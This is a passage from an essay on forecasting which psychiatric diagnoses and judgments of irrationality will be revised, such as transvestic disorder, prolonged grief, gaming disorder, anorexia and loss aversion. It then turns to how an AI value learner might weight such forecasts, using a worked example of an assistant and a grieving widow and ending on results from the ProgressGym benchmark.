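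Another problem is that the 1913 and 1930 cutoffs precede the first DSM, which appeared in 1952. Luo and colleagues list a family of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963, but these have only 110 million parameters. The next models on their list come from finance researchers and have cutoffs starting in 2000. None has a cutoff near 1970, when its training data could have included the second DSM but not the vote that changed it. Copyright is one obstacle to later cutoffs. Levine and his coauthors stopped at the end of 1930 because American works up to that date are in the public domain.

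A model with a training cutoff of 2000 could code the 1994 DSM, and researchers could then check its answers against the 2013 edition. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes how to train such a model for conversation without adding later knowledge, by screening out conversations that depend on anything from after 1999. This is the cleanest test available, but it is also one of the least informative because there were only two eliminations between those editions.

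The models with knowledge cutoffs in 1913 and 1930 suit older judgments better. Either could be used to assess the published case for England's law against sex between men, which was in force on both dates and which Parliament changed in 1967. Older judgments in other languages may also become testable, since *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduces a Classical Chinese model with its own cutoff. This would be useful because most research on disgust and condemnation comes from Europe and North America.

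Some researchers try to make a modern model behave like an old one instead. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a current model examples of period prose didn't make it write convincingly in that style. After further training on such prose, the model's output fooled an automated judge but not human readers. *TEMPO* (2026) trains modern models to use only what was known by a given date and measures how often their claims cite later information. This measure is sensible for a forecast that has to list its reasons but less suitable for coding, because a model could stop citing the later history of a diagnosis and still be influenced by it.

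For now, it is probably best to use people as the main coders and a model trained on old text as an extra one. If the model and the human coders disagree mostly about labels that were later revised, hindsight is a likely cause and someone should reread those passages. If they disagree about all kinds of labels, the model is probably too weak to be useful.

### Appiah's rival signs

A backtest could also compare these signs with ones other people have proposed. In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed three signs that a practice is heading for condemnation. The first is that people have already heard the arguments against it. The second is that its defenders tend to appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments. The third is what he calls "strategic ignorance", in which supporters avoid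 facts that would trouble them, as people who ate slave-grown sugar avoided thinking about where it came from.

In a passage quoted by the blog Afflictor, Appiah applied the signs to the American prison system and found all three. His other candidates included industrial meat production.

Appiah was looking for practices that people accept now and will condemn later, whereas a fragile label is a condemnation that people will drop. His signs can still be used if we treat the labeling itself as the practice, but they fit the case of homosexuality unevenly. Psychiatrists had certainly heard the objections by 1970. However, their leading spokesmen didn't appeal to tradition. Charles Socarides had a theory of the disorder and many unhappy patients, so a coder would probably have marked the second sign absent. Strategic ignorance fits much better, since most psychiatrists had paid little attention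 to Evelyn Hooker's tests and Alfred Kinsey's surveys for over a decade.

The backtest should include that last sign, because it captures something the other signs miss and researchers can code it without guessing at motives. They could count how many of the textbooks published between 1957 and 1970 that called homosexuality a disorder mention Hooker's results. If a field's textbooks omit the main contrary evidence, its members haven't yet had to answer it. For an obscure diagnosis, the count would often be impossible because nobody has produced any contrary evidence.

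The fact that people have already heard the arguments against a judgment, on the other hand, is probably about as useful a sign as harmlessness in the invented manual, because somebody has argued against nearly every contested judgment, including the ones that lasted. Appiah himself notes that people had argued against slavery for centuries before abolition, so the sign is also of little help in predicting when a judgment will be revised.

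Appiah concedes that it is hard to tell in advance a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, the American campaign against alcohol, and his own three signs may not distinguish them. In 1900 everybody had heard the case against drinking. Drinkers probably defended it as custom or human nature more often than as a moral good, and few probably wanted to dwell on the harm it did to some families. If so, all three signs pointed to a lasting condemnation of alcohol. He illustrates the signs with slavery, whose outcome he already knew. Testing whether they predict anything would require a count that includes the failed crusades.

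### How far to trust the forecaster

Someone still has to choose the final probability, and that person usually has an opinion about the label. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, found that people expect others to come to share their views. They asked 254 Americans for their opinions on nine subjects, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they thought public opinion would change. On every subject, most participants expected opinion to move toward their own side, from 64 percent on basketball to 91 percent on support for Donald Trump. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91 percent thought that this view would become more common in the next 20 years, compared with 47 percent of those who wanted it to be harder.

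This persisted in another study, where 602 people could earn a bonus by accurately predicting Trump's support among participants in such surveys a year later. Supporters expected it to rise to 57 percent and opponents expected it to fall to 29. The two groups disagreed much less about his current support, which supporters put at 49 percent and opponents at 37, a gap of 12 points compared with 28 for the forecasts.

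The effect was stronger when people saw their opinion as a matter of fact. Researchers asked people which of two phone operating systems would be more popular in five years. Among participants who had first written down why a sensible person might choose the system they preferred, 85 percent predicted that system, compared with 70 percent of those who had written down why a sensible person might choose the rival. Writing a few sentences for the other side reduced the effect, but most people still expected their preferred system to be more popular.

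The participants were ordinary people answering quick questions online, and someone who expects agreement may turn out to be right. But critics of a diagnosis tend to think the facts are on their side, so this bias is likely to make them overestimate the chance that it will be withdrawn. A forecasting team should record which outcome each member hopes for and report the average probability for each camp. If the critics say 40 percent and the defenders say 5, reporting only the combined average of 22.5 percent would hide the gap between them.

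Expertise is only a modest safeguard against forecasting errors. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked 86 teams of scientists to predict 12 measures of American society, including political polarization, racial bias and life satisfaction, for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The teams had just over three years of past data. The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which assumes the next change is unpredictable) and a straight-line trend.

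The scientists were significantly more accurate than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In a second tournament, with 120 teams and a six-month horizon, they were significantly more accurate than all three on five. They also did no better than the public on most measures in the first tournament, the only one that compared the two groups.

Teams that used past data were more accurate than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple models did better than complicated ones. Having published on the subject and having entered a forecasting tournament before each helped slightly. The experts' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

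The tournament took place in the first year of a pandemic, when prediction was unusually hard, and its forecasters predicted monthly averages of public attitudes rather than a committee's decision about a diagnosis. Researchers did much better at predicting whether a particular finding would replicate, with a prediction market right 78 percent of the time. Predicting whether a committee will revise one label may be more like that task. Still, the tournament is a good reason to start from the base rate, adjust it by a few measured ratios, and distrust a forecaster with an elaborate theory of why a particular diagnosis is bound to be revised.

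Forecasts about current labels avoid hindsight altogether. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes questions about the future as a stronger safeguard than trying to detect memorization from suspiciously good scores. But testing these forecasts requires a wait, which for a diagnostic manual has usually been more than a decade. A team that wants to use both methods should run the backtest and publish its forecasts for current labels at the same time, with the ratios fixed before either result is known.

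## Scoring five present-day judgments

Nobody appears to have run the backtest, so the likelihood ratios used to score current labels are partly guesswork. Scoring a few labels still shows which guesses matter. The five scored here are transvestic disorder, prolonged grief disorder, gaming disorder, anorexia nervosa, and the judgment that loss aversion is a mistake.

The probabilities below are rough estimates made for this exercise. Those for the four diagnoses start from the 1 percent chance of withdrawal per edition and assume the equivalent of one new edition by the end of 2040. That assumption could be wrong because the next DSM has no fixed timetable. The American Psychiatric Association's announcement of its plans mentions none of the four diagnoses. "Withdrawal" has the same strict meaning as in the earlier question about fetishism.

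None of the five normally involves an unwilling victim. The first sign is present every time, so it can't help to rank them.

### Transvestic disorder

Under DSM-5-TR, a man has transvestic disorder if cross-dressing has aroused him intensely and repeatedly for at least six months, and if this causes him significant distress or impairs his life at work or elsewhere. Brown's *Transvestic Disorder*, a medical reference article revised in October 2025, reports that up to 3 percent of men have been aroused by cross-dressing at least once. Far fewer do it regularly, and most of those who do are not distressed.

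ICD-11 has no separate diagnosis for fetishistic transvestism, only a residual category for solitary or consensual behavior. *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases* (Krueger, Reed and colleagues, 2017) gives the reasons of the working group that proposed the change. ICD-10 had defined the condition as little more than wearing the other sex's clothes for sexual excitement. The group concluded that governments did not need to count or treat people who do this, because the behavior involves no inherent harm and often no distress.

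The disgust test ends with nearly the same question, whether a neutral committee would introduce the label today if it didn't already exist. The working group answered no, at least for a separate diagnosis, so the second sign is present. Measuring public disgust directly would not have helped. In *Risky Sexual Behavior, Paraphilic Interest, and Sexual Offending*, young adults in Hong Kong had negative or "repulsive" attitudes toward every unusual sexual interest on the list, including voyeurism, which both manuals keep as a diagnosis.

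The third sign is weaker than it looks. While the Association was drafting DSM-5, the transgender advocacy group NCTE called for removing the diagnosis entirely in *Updated DSM Draft Expands Harmful "Transvestic Disorder" Diagnosis*. The National LGBTQ Task Force's *Invalidating Transgender Identities* objected that DSM-5 had added "autogynephilia" (arousal at the thought of oneself as a woman) to the definition. Both groups were largely defending trans people, who fear that clinicians will mistake their identity for a fetish. The men who receive the diagnosis may have different views, and most men who cross-dress never see a clinician about it.

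Some of those men do suffer. Brown describes a cycle in which a man throws out all his women's clothing, buys more and feels ashamed again. A diagnosis gives his clinician a reason to treat him and an entry for the insurance form. But Brown connects much of this shame with unsupportive partners, and men usually come for evaluation because of an unhappy spouse, a court, or fear for their job or reputation. ICD-11 excludes distress that comes only from rejection and offers a code for counseling instead, while the DSM criteria have no such exclusion. No drug works reliably, and nobody has run a randomized trial of any treatment. Psychotherapy aims mainly at self-acceptance, which doesn't fit well with the view that the condition itself is the problem.

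Foreign precedents have so far not persuaded American psychiatrists to drop the diagnosis. Krueger and colleagues report that Sweden removed it from its national list in 2009, Norway in 2010 and Finland in 2011. The American Psychiatric Association still kept it in 2013. Krueger and colleagues also expect the ICD and the DSM to differ, because the ICD serves the public health needs of 194 governments and the DSM has historically reflected the concerns of American psychiatrists.

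On the other hand, one of the working group's main reasons for keeping the remaining paraphilic disorders among the mental disorders was that courts rely on them, for example when committing sex offenders to institutions. That is a reason to keep pedophilic disorder, but it hardly applies to transvestic disorder.

A reasonable estimate is a 10 to 30 percent chance that by 31 December 2040 the Association will have published a manual with no separate diagnosis for transvestic disorder. Reaching the middle of that range, 20 percent, requires evidence that multiplies the starting odds by about 25. The World Health Organization's decision matters most, and without it the estimate would be about 5 percent. The working group's reasoning is the main evidence for both that decision and the second sign, so counting each at full strength would exaggerate the total.

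The diagnosis could also lose its separate label without making the forecast come true. One of the Association's subcommittees has proposed diagnoses with different levels of specificity. If the next manual had a single "paraphilic disorder" that listed cross-dressing as a subtype, the answer would still be no.

### Prolonged grief disorder

Suppose a woman's husband died eight months ago. She longs for him most of the day, feels numb and has stopped seeing her friends. She may already have prolonged grief disorder under ICD-11, which requires symptoms for at least six months. DSM-5-TR sets the threshold for adults at 12 months, so she can't meet its criteria for another four months. *When the body speaks of loss* explains that both manuals also require her grief to exceed what is normal in her society and culture.

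The World Health Organization adopted the diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in 2019, and the American Psychiatric Association did so in 2022. Committees at both organizations have therefore recently answered yes to the question at the end of the disgust test. The second sign is absent, because grief does not generally disgust people and the case for the label depends on suffering and impairment.

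The third sign is harder to judge. Bereaved people don't appear to have a campaign like the one against transvestic disorder, and they don't form a lasting community that could run one. Some may value their grief as loyalty to the person who died, and others may reject the label but still want help.

The best argument for the diagnosis is that it identifies a minority who don't recover as most people do and who respond to a specific treatment. *Associated Comorbidities and Clinical Features of Prolonged Grief Disorder Diagnosis*, a March 2026 study of health records, notes that the criteria came from research that followed mourners over time and found a reliable set of symptoms. In trials published in 2005 and 2014, the psychiatrist Katherine Shear and her colleagues found that a therapy designed for this kind of grief helped more patients than a standard therapy for depression.

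Critics worry about turning mourning into an illness, and the boundary is easy for them to criticize. Two groups of experts looked at much the same research and chose thresholds that differ by a factor of two, which probably would not have happened if the condition had an obvious starting point.

Estimates of how many people have prolonged grief disorder also vary. Studies of bereaved adults in the general population give figures from 3 to 10 percent, with 7.7 percent in a recent Italian study, while some pooled estimates reach 10 to 15 percent. This is partly because researchers have studied several versions of the condition, under names such as complicated grief and traumatic grief. In *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combined studies from the pandemic, intending to include only those that used standard tools for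 the two current definitions. In *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, Eisma (2026) objects that they didn't keep to this, and that the current definitions have limited resemblance to several earlier ones.

Findings about an older version of the diagnosis don't automatically support the new one, but uncertainty over the boundary is more likely to make a committee redraw it than abandon the diagnosis. The chance that the Association will have withdrawn prolonged grief disorder by the end of 2040 is perhaps 2 to 5 percent. This is slightly above the base rate because there has been less time to test a new diagnosis. One precedent is "gross stress reaction", which lasted for only one edition. The chance that the Association will change the 12-month threshold is much higher, perhaps 15 to 30 percent.

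New evidence about treatment could change the first estimate most. If large trials found that the specialized therapy worked no better than ordinary support, the diagnosis would lose its most practical justification, and it would be reasonable to put the chance that it is withdrawn at 10 percent.

The cultural requirement means the label can also change without a vote. If people in some country came to see two years of intense mourning as normal, a widow there could stop having the disorder even though neither her grief nor the manual had changed.

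### Gaming disorder

In 2017 researchers led by Espen Aarseth, who studies video games, published an open letter asking the World Health Organization to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria were based too heavily on those for drug addiction and gambling, and that the label would stigmatize healthy children who play a lot. In a 2018 reply to a follow-up paper by many of the same critics, Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues defended the proposal, arguing that people were already seeking help for uncontrolled gaming and that a recognized diagnosis would help them get it.

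The World Health Organization adopted gaming disorder as a diagnosis in 2019. The diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, giving games priority over other activities, and continuing to play despite negative consequences, together with significant impairment in important areas of life. Since 2013, the American Psychiatric Association has listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study, and it kept that listing in its 2022 revision. Because only one of the two organizations has adopted the label so far, coders could reasonably disagree about the second sign.

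Older people's contempt for how the young spend their time might be distorting judgments about gaming, while disgust has little to do with them. Coders should treat this contempt as they treat disgust, discarding the claim that gaming is a waste of a life and keeping the claim that someone has lost his job because he can't stop playing.

Eight years after that exchange, the two sides still haven't settled the main issue. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, describe a continuing debate over whether the diagnosis is valid and applies across cultures. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use*, from September 2026, finds no consensus on how to define or measure the problem.

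Estimates of prevalence depend on how the disorder is defined. *The relationship between heart rate variability and eye movement characteristics in adolescents* cites a pooled estimate that 9.9 percent of adolescents and young adults in 33 countries have internet gaming disorder, as defined in the American DSM-5. In *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, de Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026) applied both sets of criteria to a large, representative sample of young Swiss men. The ICD-11 criteria identified fewer cases and may pick out the more severe ones. Since more than 90 percent of adolescents play video games, a critic could say that studies like those behind the 9.9 percent figure are counting enthusiasts, but that objection applies only weakly to the ICD-11 diagnosis.

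Asking players what they think of the label mostly reaches people who don't have the disorder. Someone who plays for two hours a night and keeps up with his work doesn't have it, so his objection resembles a moderate drinker's objection to the diagnosis of alcohol dependence. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* notes that research has relied heavily on surveys of mainly healthy people, although self-reports both overstate and understate symptoms. Critics have asked for more studies of patients. People who come to a clinic because they can't stop playing support the diagnosis, at least for themselves, though some may be teenagers whose parents made the appointment.

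Perhaps the most important question is whether uncontrolled gaming is a separate disorder or a way of coping with another one. De Ternay and colleagues found that depression was associated with gaming disorder under both definitions, but anxiety only under the American one. Neither finding shows which problem came first. Researchers could treat the depression in one group of patients and the gaming in another, then see whether the untreated problem also disappears.

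The World Health Organization has an estimated 2 to 7 percent chance of withdrawing gaming disorder as a separate diagnosis by the end of 2040. Multiplying the starting odds by about four to account for the critics' case gives 4 percent. Those starting odds come from the DSM's base rate because nobody has made an equivalent count for the ICD. The last two editions of the ICD were nearly three decades apart, so the organization may not finish a twelfth by 2040, and would then have to amend the current edition to withdraw the diagnosis in time. If studies showed that treating depression usually ended the gaming problem, the estimate should rise to around 15 percent. At present, the American Psychiatric Association seems more likely to adopt the diagnosis than the World Health Organization is to drop it.

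### Anorexia nervosa

A forecaster who only counted signs would badly overestimate the chance that the diagnosis of anorexia will be withdrawn. Anorexia has no unwilling victim, and in interviews some patients said they valued the illness more than their health. If the forecaster recorded those statements as rejection of the label and used the likelihood ratio of 6 from the invented manual, the estimated chance of withdrawal would rise from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent, higher than the estimate for prolonged grief.

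Anorexia's death rate is the most obvious reason not to believe this. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, describe it as one of the highest for any psychiatric disorder. In an English study based on primary care records, *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, people with anorexia died at about 3.5 times the rate of comparable people (95 percent confidence interval 2.4 to 5.0). A Swedish study focused on childhood diabetes, *Incidence, prevalence and mortality of anorexia nervosa*, found a ratio of 8.3 and cites earlier estimates of about 6. Different comparison groups and methods could account for much of the gap, but all the studies found a large excess of deaths.

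Mortality alone doesn't make a condition a mental disorder. Climbing the highest Himalayan peaks is also dangerous, and psychiatrists don't diagnose the climbers. Bulimia is a diagnosis even though the English study found no clear increase in deaths among people who have it. Anorexia differs from mountaineering because many patients describe being at war with themselves during the illness, and many who recover reject the values they had while ill, whereas climbers who come home safely are usually glad they went.

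The patients' endorsement therefore fares badly on the timing check. It also fares badly on independence, because there is evidence of serious harm apart from what patients say about their diagnosis. The second sign is absent, since the case for the label would persuade any neutral committee even if nobody had ever found extreme thinness disturbing. Clinicians can use the label to dismiss whatever a patient says, which is the best argument against it, but this hardly justifies deleting the diagnosis.

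The chance that the American Psychiatric Association will have withdrawn anorexia nervosa as a diagnosis by the end of 2040 is probably between 0.2 and 1 percent. The wording of the question affects this estimate more than any plausible new evidence would. Mergers, which don't count here, have been much more common than outright deletions. A future committee might combine several eating disorders into one with different grades of severity, which wouldn't make the patients any less ill. A forecast that counted mergers should be closer to 5 or 10 percent.

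### Loss aversion

Suppose a woman can bet once on a fair coin, winning $150 or losing $100. The bet is worth $25 to her on average, but many people would refuse it. Psychologists describe this reluctance with a coefficient, λ, which measures how much more heavily a person weighs a loss than an equal gain. In the simplest model, she accepts only if the prize is more than λ times the possible loss.

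In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. Researchers have since pooled many other estimates. For each average, the table shows the smallest prize for which a person with that λ would risk $100.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Smallest acceptable prize |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 2.25 | $225 |
| Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) | 1.955 | $196 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) | 1.49 to 1.73 | $149 to $173 |
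| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) | 1.31 | $131 |

The largest of these analyses, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and gave a 95 percent probability that the true average is between 1.82 and 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with the two smaller analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt used 33 studies of consumers' brand choices, and their two figures come from a basic and a more elaborate model. Walasek and his coauthors used 17 studies of gambles with money and found statistically significant loss aversion in only about a third of their data sets.

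Whether the woman's refusal is typical depends on which estimate is used. A person with a λ of 1.955 would refuse the bet, while one with a λ of 1.31 would take it. A value learner that assumed the higher figure could wrongly conclude that someone who accepts the bet is unusually reckless.

None of these numbers shows that loss aversion is a mistake, because they describe how people choose and the label depends on how they ought to choose. The best argument for the label is that the same offer may come up many times. If she takes the bet 100 times, she can expect to win $2,500, and her chance of losing money overall is about 2 percent. If she refuses every time because each bet feels bad on its own, she gives up a nearly certain gain to avoid a series of small disappointments. Life is full of small risks like this, so people who judge each one on its own can miss out on a lot.

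Defenders of loss aversion reply that the disappointments are real. If losing $100 hurts her twice as much as winning $100 pleases her, she is correctly taking her own feelings into account, and nobody else can tell her how much a loss should hurt. Researchers can test part of this dispute by measuring whether losses hurt as much as people expect. In experiments published in 2006, Deborah Kermer and colleagues found that losing a gamble upset people less than they had predicted, which suggests at least some loss aversion is an error of prediction. But the experiments used small sums, and they can't settle the matter for someone who would miss a rent payment if she lost, since no special theory is needed to see that refusing the bet is sensible for her.

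The most useful sign suited to judgments of irrationality would be whether people who can restate the argument about the 100 bets still refuse a single bet. A failure to replicate is less likely to lead to revision, because the pooled estimates of the effect vary in size but all exceed 1.

No committee will ever vote on this, so the forecast needs a survey:

> In a survey taken between 2035 and 2040 of at least 200 researchers who have published on decision-making, will more than half say that a person who can easily afford to lose $100 makes no mistake by refusing a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or winning $150?

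The estimate is 30 to 60 percent, provided that someone runs the survey. The range is wide mainly because nobody appears to have asked a representative group of today's researchers the question. If 30 percent now said it was not a mistake, the estimate should fall to about 15 percent. If 60 percent said so, most experts would already have abandoned the label, so there would be no revision to forecast.

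### Where the signs mislead

All the figures in this table are the rough estimates explained above.

| Label | Weak case once disgust is removed? | Do the labeled people reject it? | Revision by the end of 2040 | Estimate | What would change the estimate most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transvestic disorder | Yes, for a separate diagnosis | Advocacy groups do; most cross-dressers' views are unknown | Withdrawn from the DSM | 10–30% | Ignoring the World Health Organization's decision: about 5% |
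| Prolonged grief disorder | No | Little evidence | Withdrawn from the DSM | 2–5% | Failure of the specialized therapy in large trials: about 10% |
| Gaming disorder | Disputed | Many players might, but few of them have it | Withdrawn from the ICD | 2–7% | Proof that treating depression usually ends it: about 15% |
| Anorexia nervosa | No | Some do while ill, fewer after recovery | Withdrawn from the DSM | 0.2–1% | Counting mergers: 5–10% |
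| Loss aversion is a mistake | Disgust plays no part | Untested after explanation | Most surveyed researchers reject the label | 30–60% | A survey today: about 15% if only 30% reject the label now |

The percentages in the last row aren't directly comparable with the others. Institutions must act before any of the four diagnoses changes, whereas most researchers can change their minds without a formal proposal.

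None of the three signs appears in the last column. Harmlessness was the same for every label. The labeled people's view was misleading for anorexia until the check on timing corrected it, and for gaming disorder it came mostly from people who don't have the condition. The second sign was the most useful, but mainly because recent committees had already decided whether they would introduce the label. For homosexuality in 1970, a forecaster would have had to judge that without them.

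A backtest could easily include the evidence that mattered. Coders can record whether a national or international body had already dropped a label by the cutoff date, whether the condition clearly shortened lives, and whether a trial had shown that treatment for that particular diagnosis worked. Adding these signs would still need care. The eighth edition of the other major manual, the ICD, which the World Health Organization approved in 1965, gave homosexuality its own category for the first time. Someone who relied on the ICD in 1970 would have concluded that the label was becoming more secure.

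## Using the forecast when a system learns values

Even an accurate forecast that experts will revise a label doesn't show that the label is wrong. A committee may change a diagnosis because of new evidence, but also because insurers need different codes or professional fashion has changed. Only a predicted change that responds to evidence gives a value learner a reason to doubt the label now.

### Believing today what one expects to learn tomorrow

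The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, asks how people's present opinions should fit with the opinions they expect to hold later. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance of rain on the evening news and follows a manual to update the forecast overnight. Someone reads the manual and finds that whatever data arrive, the morning forecast will be below 20 percent. The evening forecast is therefore defective even before any new data arrive. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold, which he calls the General Reflection Principle.

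A stricter version gives a single number. Let *P*₀(*A*) be a person's present credence in a claim *A*, meaning her degree of belief from 0 to 1, and let *P*ₜ(*A*) be her credence at a later time *t*. If she trusts her later judgment, then on the assumption that it will be *q*, she should believe *A* to degree *q*:

*P*₀(*A* | *P*ₜ(*A*) = *q*) = *q*.

She doesn't know which value *q* will take, so she weights each possible value by its probability:

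*P*₀(*A*) = Σ *q*ᵢ × *P*₀(*P*ₜ(*A*) = *q*ᵢ).

A person's confidence in a claim today should therefore equal the confidence they expect, on average, to have in it later. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026), a physics paper, sets out this rule for a gambler pricing bets. Someone with an even chance of being either 90 percent or 50 percent sure tomorrow should be 70 percent sure today.

The rule applies only to changes of mind that count as learning. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would make him want to sail toward them, so he had himself tied to the mast. Foreseeing this desire gave him no reason to adopt it in advance. Van Fraassen acknowledges that most of the critics' counterexamples were like this one, and *Reflections on Reflection* (1994) calls his principle counterintuitive. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) describes it as a principle about learning,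 or "favorable epistemic changes in general". According to *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, the range version holds for someone who changes her mind only by taking in new evidence, forgets nothing, and always knows what time it is.

A value learner that forecasts a revision is predicting a committee's opinion, which may change for good reasons or bad ones. To apply the rule, it has to estimate what it would itself believe after learning of the committee's decision. That belief should be quite different from today's if the committee would be responding to good evidence, but the same if something like the sirens' song would be distorting the committee's judgment.

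The rule also doesn't determine which belief should change. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) notes that someone who violates reflection is incoherent, but that the principle gives no method for fixing this. A person who is very confident in a label but expects evidence against it can become less confident or decide that her forecast was exaggerated.

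Reflection can lead people to add labels as well as drop them. A well-founded forecast that a committee will recognize a new disorder is a reason to take the condition more seriously now. The DSM-5 team added far more disorders than it eliminated, so a system that expected only deletions would miss most of the changes.

### A widow and a memorial

Suppose a widow spends an hour every night talking to a digital memorial that answers in her husband's recorded voice. She asks an AI assistant to open it. The assistant can steer her toward something else, comply without comment, or ask how the evenings make her feel and offer to help her find support.

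Her evenings may be a symptom of something like prolonged grief disorder, or they may be how she wants to remember him. Her behavior fits both readings, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better for her.

| Assistant's action | If this is disorder | If this is what she values |
|---|---|---|
| Steer her away | 6 | −10 |
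| Comply | −8 | 5 |
| Ask and offer help | 2 | 3 |

Steering helps her most if she is ill, but takes away something precious if she isn't. Asking is second best either way. If *p* is the assistant's credence that this is disorder, the expected payoffs are:

- steer: 6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 16*p* − 10
- comply: −8*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 13*p*
- ask: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

Asking is best when *p* is between 1/6 and 13/17 (about 0.76). Complying is best below that range, and steering is best above it, where 16*p* − 10 is greater than 3 − *p*.

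Going by today's experts, the assistant has a credence of 0.9. Steering is then worth 4.4 and asking 2.1, so it steers.

Now add a forecast. There is a 40 percent chance that psychiatrists will revise the label because of new evidence, which would leave the assistant's credence at 0.3. If they don't, its credence will rise to 0.95, because the label will have survived a period in which contrary evidence could have turned up. The expected future credence is

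0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.69.

At a credence of 0.69, asking is worth 2.31 and steering only 1.04, so the assistant should ask. The original credence of 0.9 satisfied van Fraassen's range principle, since it lies between 0.3 and 0.95, but it broke the averaging rule. Anyone who keeps 0.9 and accepts 0.3 and 0.95 must put the chance of such a revision at only about 8 percent.

The forecast makes no difference if the revision would only follow fashion. Suppose psychiatrists would drop the label only because their colleagues in other countries had stopped using it. Their decision would then be no evidence about whether the widow was ill. The assistant's credence would be 0.9 with or without a revision, so its expected future credence would also be 0.9. Steering would still be the better choice, even if the revision were certain.

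Real revisions usually reflect a mixture of evidence and fashion. If fashion accounted for half of the 40 percent chance of revision, and the assistant could later tell which kind of revision had occurred, the chance of an evidence-based revision would be only 20 percent. The expected credence would then be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.82, which is high enough to favor steering. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both whether a committee will revise a judgment and why it would do so.

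The committee's published reasons are the best guide to how much a system should learn from a revision. A revision deserves more weight if it rests on data or arguments that an outsider can check, or if bodies with different interests reach it separately. Arguments about which standard to apply also count as evidence. A system that accepted only new data would have ignored Robert Spitzer's definition of disorder, and with it half of the case for removing homosexuality from the manual.

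With these payoffs, asking is the better choice only if the chance of an evidence-based revision exceeds about 29 percent. Few diagnoses have a chance close to that. The earlier estimate for prolonged grief disorder was 2 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, the expected credence would be about 0.92, so the assistant would still steer.

### Fixing, dropping, weighting or updating the label

A developer could permanently set the assistant's credence in the label at today's 0.9, or drop the label and have the assistant treat whatever the widow does as what she wants. The developer could also weight the label by the forecast, update it whenever new evidence arrives, or do both.

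The table compares the expected payoffs of these methods in two equal periods of the future, before and after psychiatrists decide whether to revise the label. It assumes that 0.69 is the right credence in the first period.

| Method | Before the decision | After the decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix at 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.08 |
| Drop | −3.97 | −3.97 | −7.94 |
| Weight by the forecast, never update | 2.31 | 2.31 | 4.62 |
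| Update, but ignore the forecast | 1.04 | 4.20 | 5.24 |
| Weight and update | 2.31 | 4.20 | 6.51 |

The 4.20 comes from choosing the best action once the outcome is known. If the judgment is revised, the credence is 0.3 and asking is worth 2.7. If it isn't, the credence is 0.95 and steering is worth 5.2. The weighted average is 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 5.2 = 4.20.

Dropping the label does worst here because the widow is probably ill. It also assumes that she is well, because it treats everything she does as her preference. Updating is worth more than forecasting in this example, and the forecast stops mattering once the decision arrives. Forecasting is more valuable when decisions are slow, because the period before the decision lasts longer. Editions of the DSM have come about 15 years apart, so a label could affect a great many people before a committee removes it.

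Asking also produces evidence about the widow, which can outweigh anything known about the label. Suppose she says that the evenings comfort her and she wants to continue, and that a widow who is well is twice as likely to say this as one who is ill. The credence in disorder falls from 0.69 to 0.53. Suppose the assistant also learns that she still works and sees her friends, and that this is eight times as common among widows who are well. The credence falls to 0.12, and the assistant should open the memorial. Her work and friendships count for more than her answer because illness could have shaped the answer.

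### Training a model on where values seem to be heading

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on diagnoses, but researchers have compared following people's values with predicting them. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, mostly books and legal documents. They used it to train 18 language models, with a small and a large one to stand in for the people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. To compare values, they asked a model thousands of questions about morality and worldview and summarized its answers as 19 numbers.

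The prediction test, PG-Predict, goes through the centuries in order. At each step, the system being tested is trained on the answers that century's stand-in prefers. The score depends on how closely the system's values match those of the stand-ins, with extra weight on later centuries. A perfect score is 45.

The "following" methods train on the present century's preferences. The "extrapolating" methods first project the trend in past preferences one or two centuries ahead, then train on the projection. Both kinds can continue from the previous century's system or start from scratch. Qiu and colleagues also tried two standard training techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a separate model of people's preferences and trains the system against it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the system on the preferences directly.

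| Method | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow, continuing | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Follow, starting afresh | 16.8 | 31.3 |
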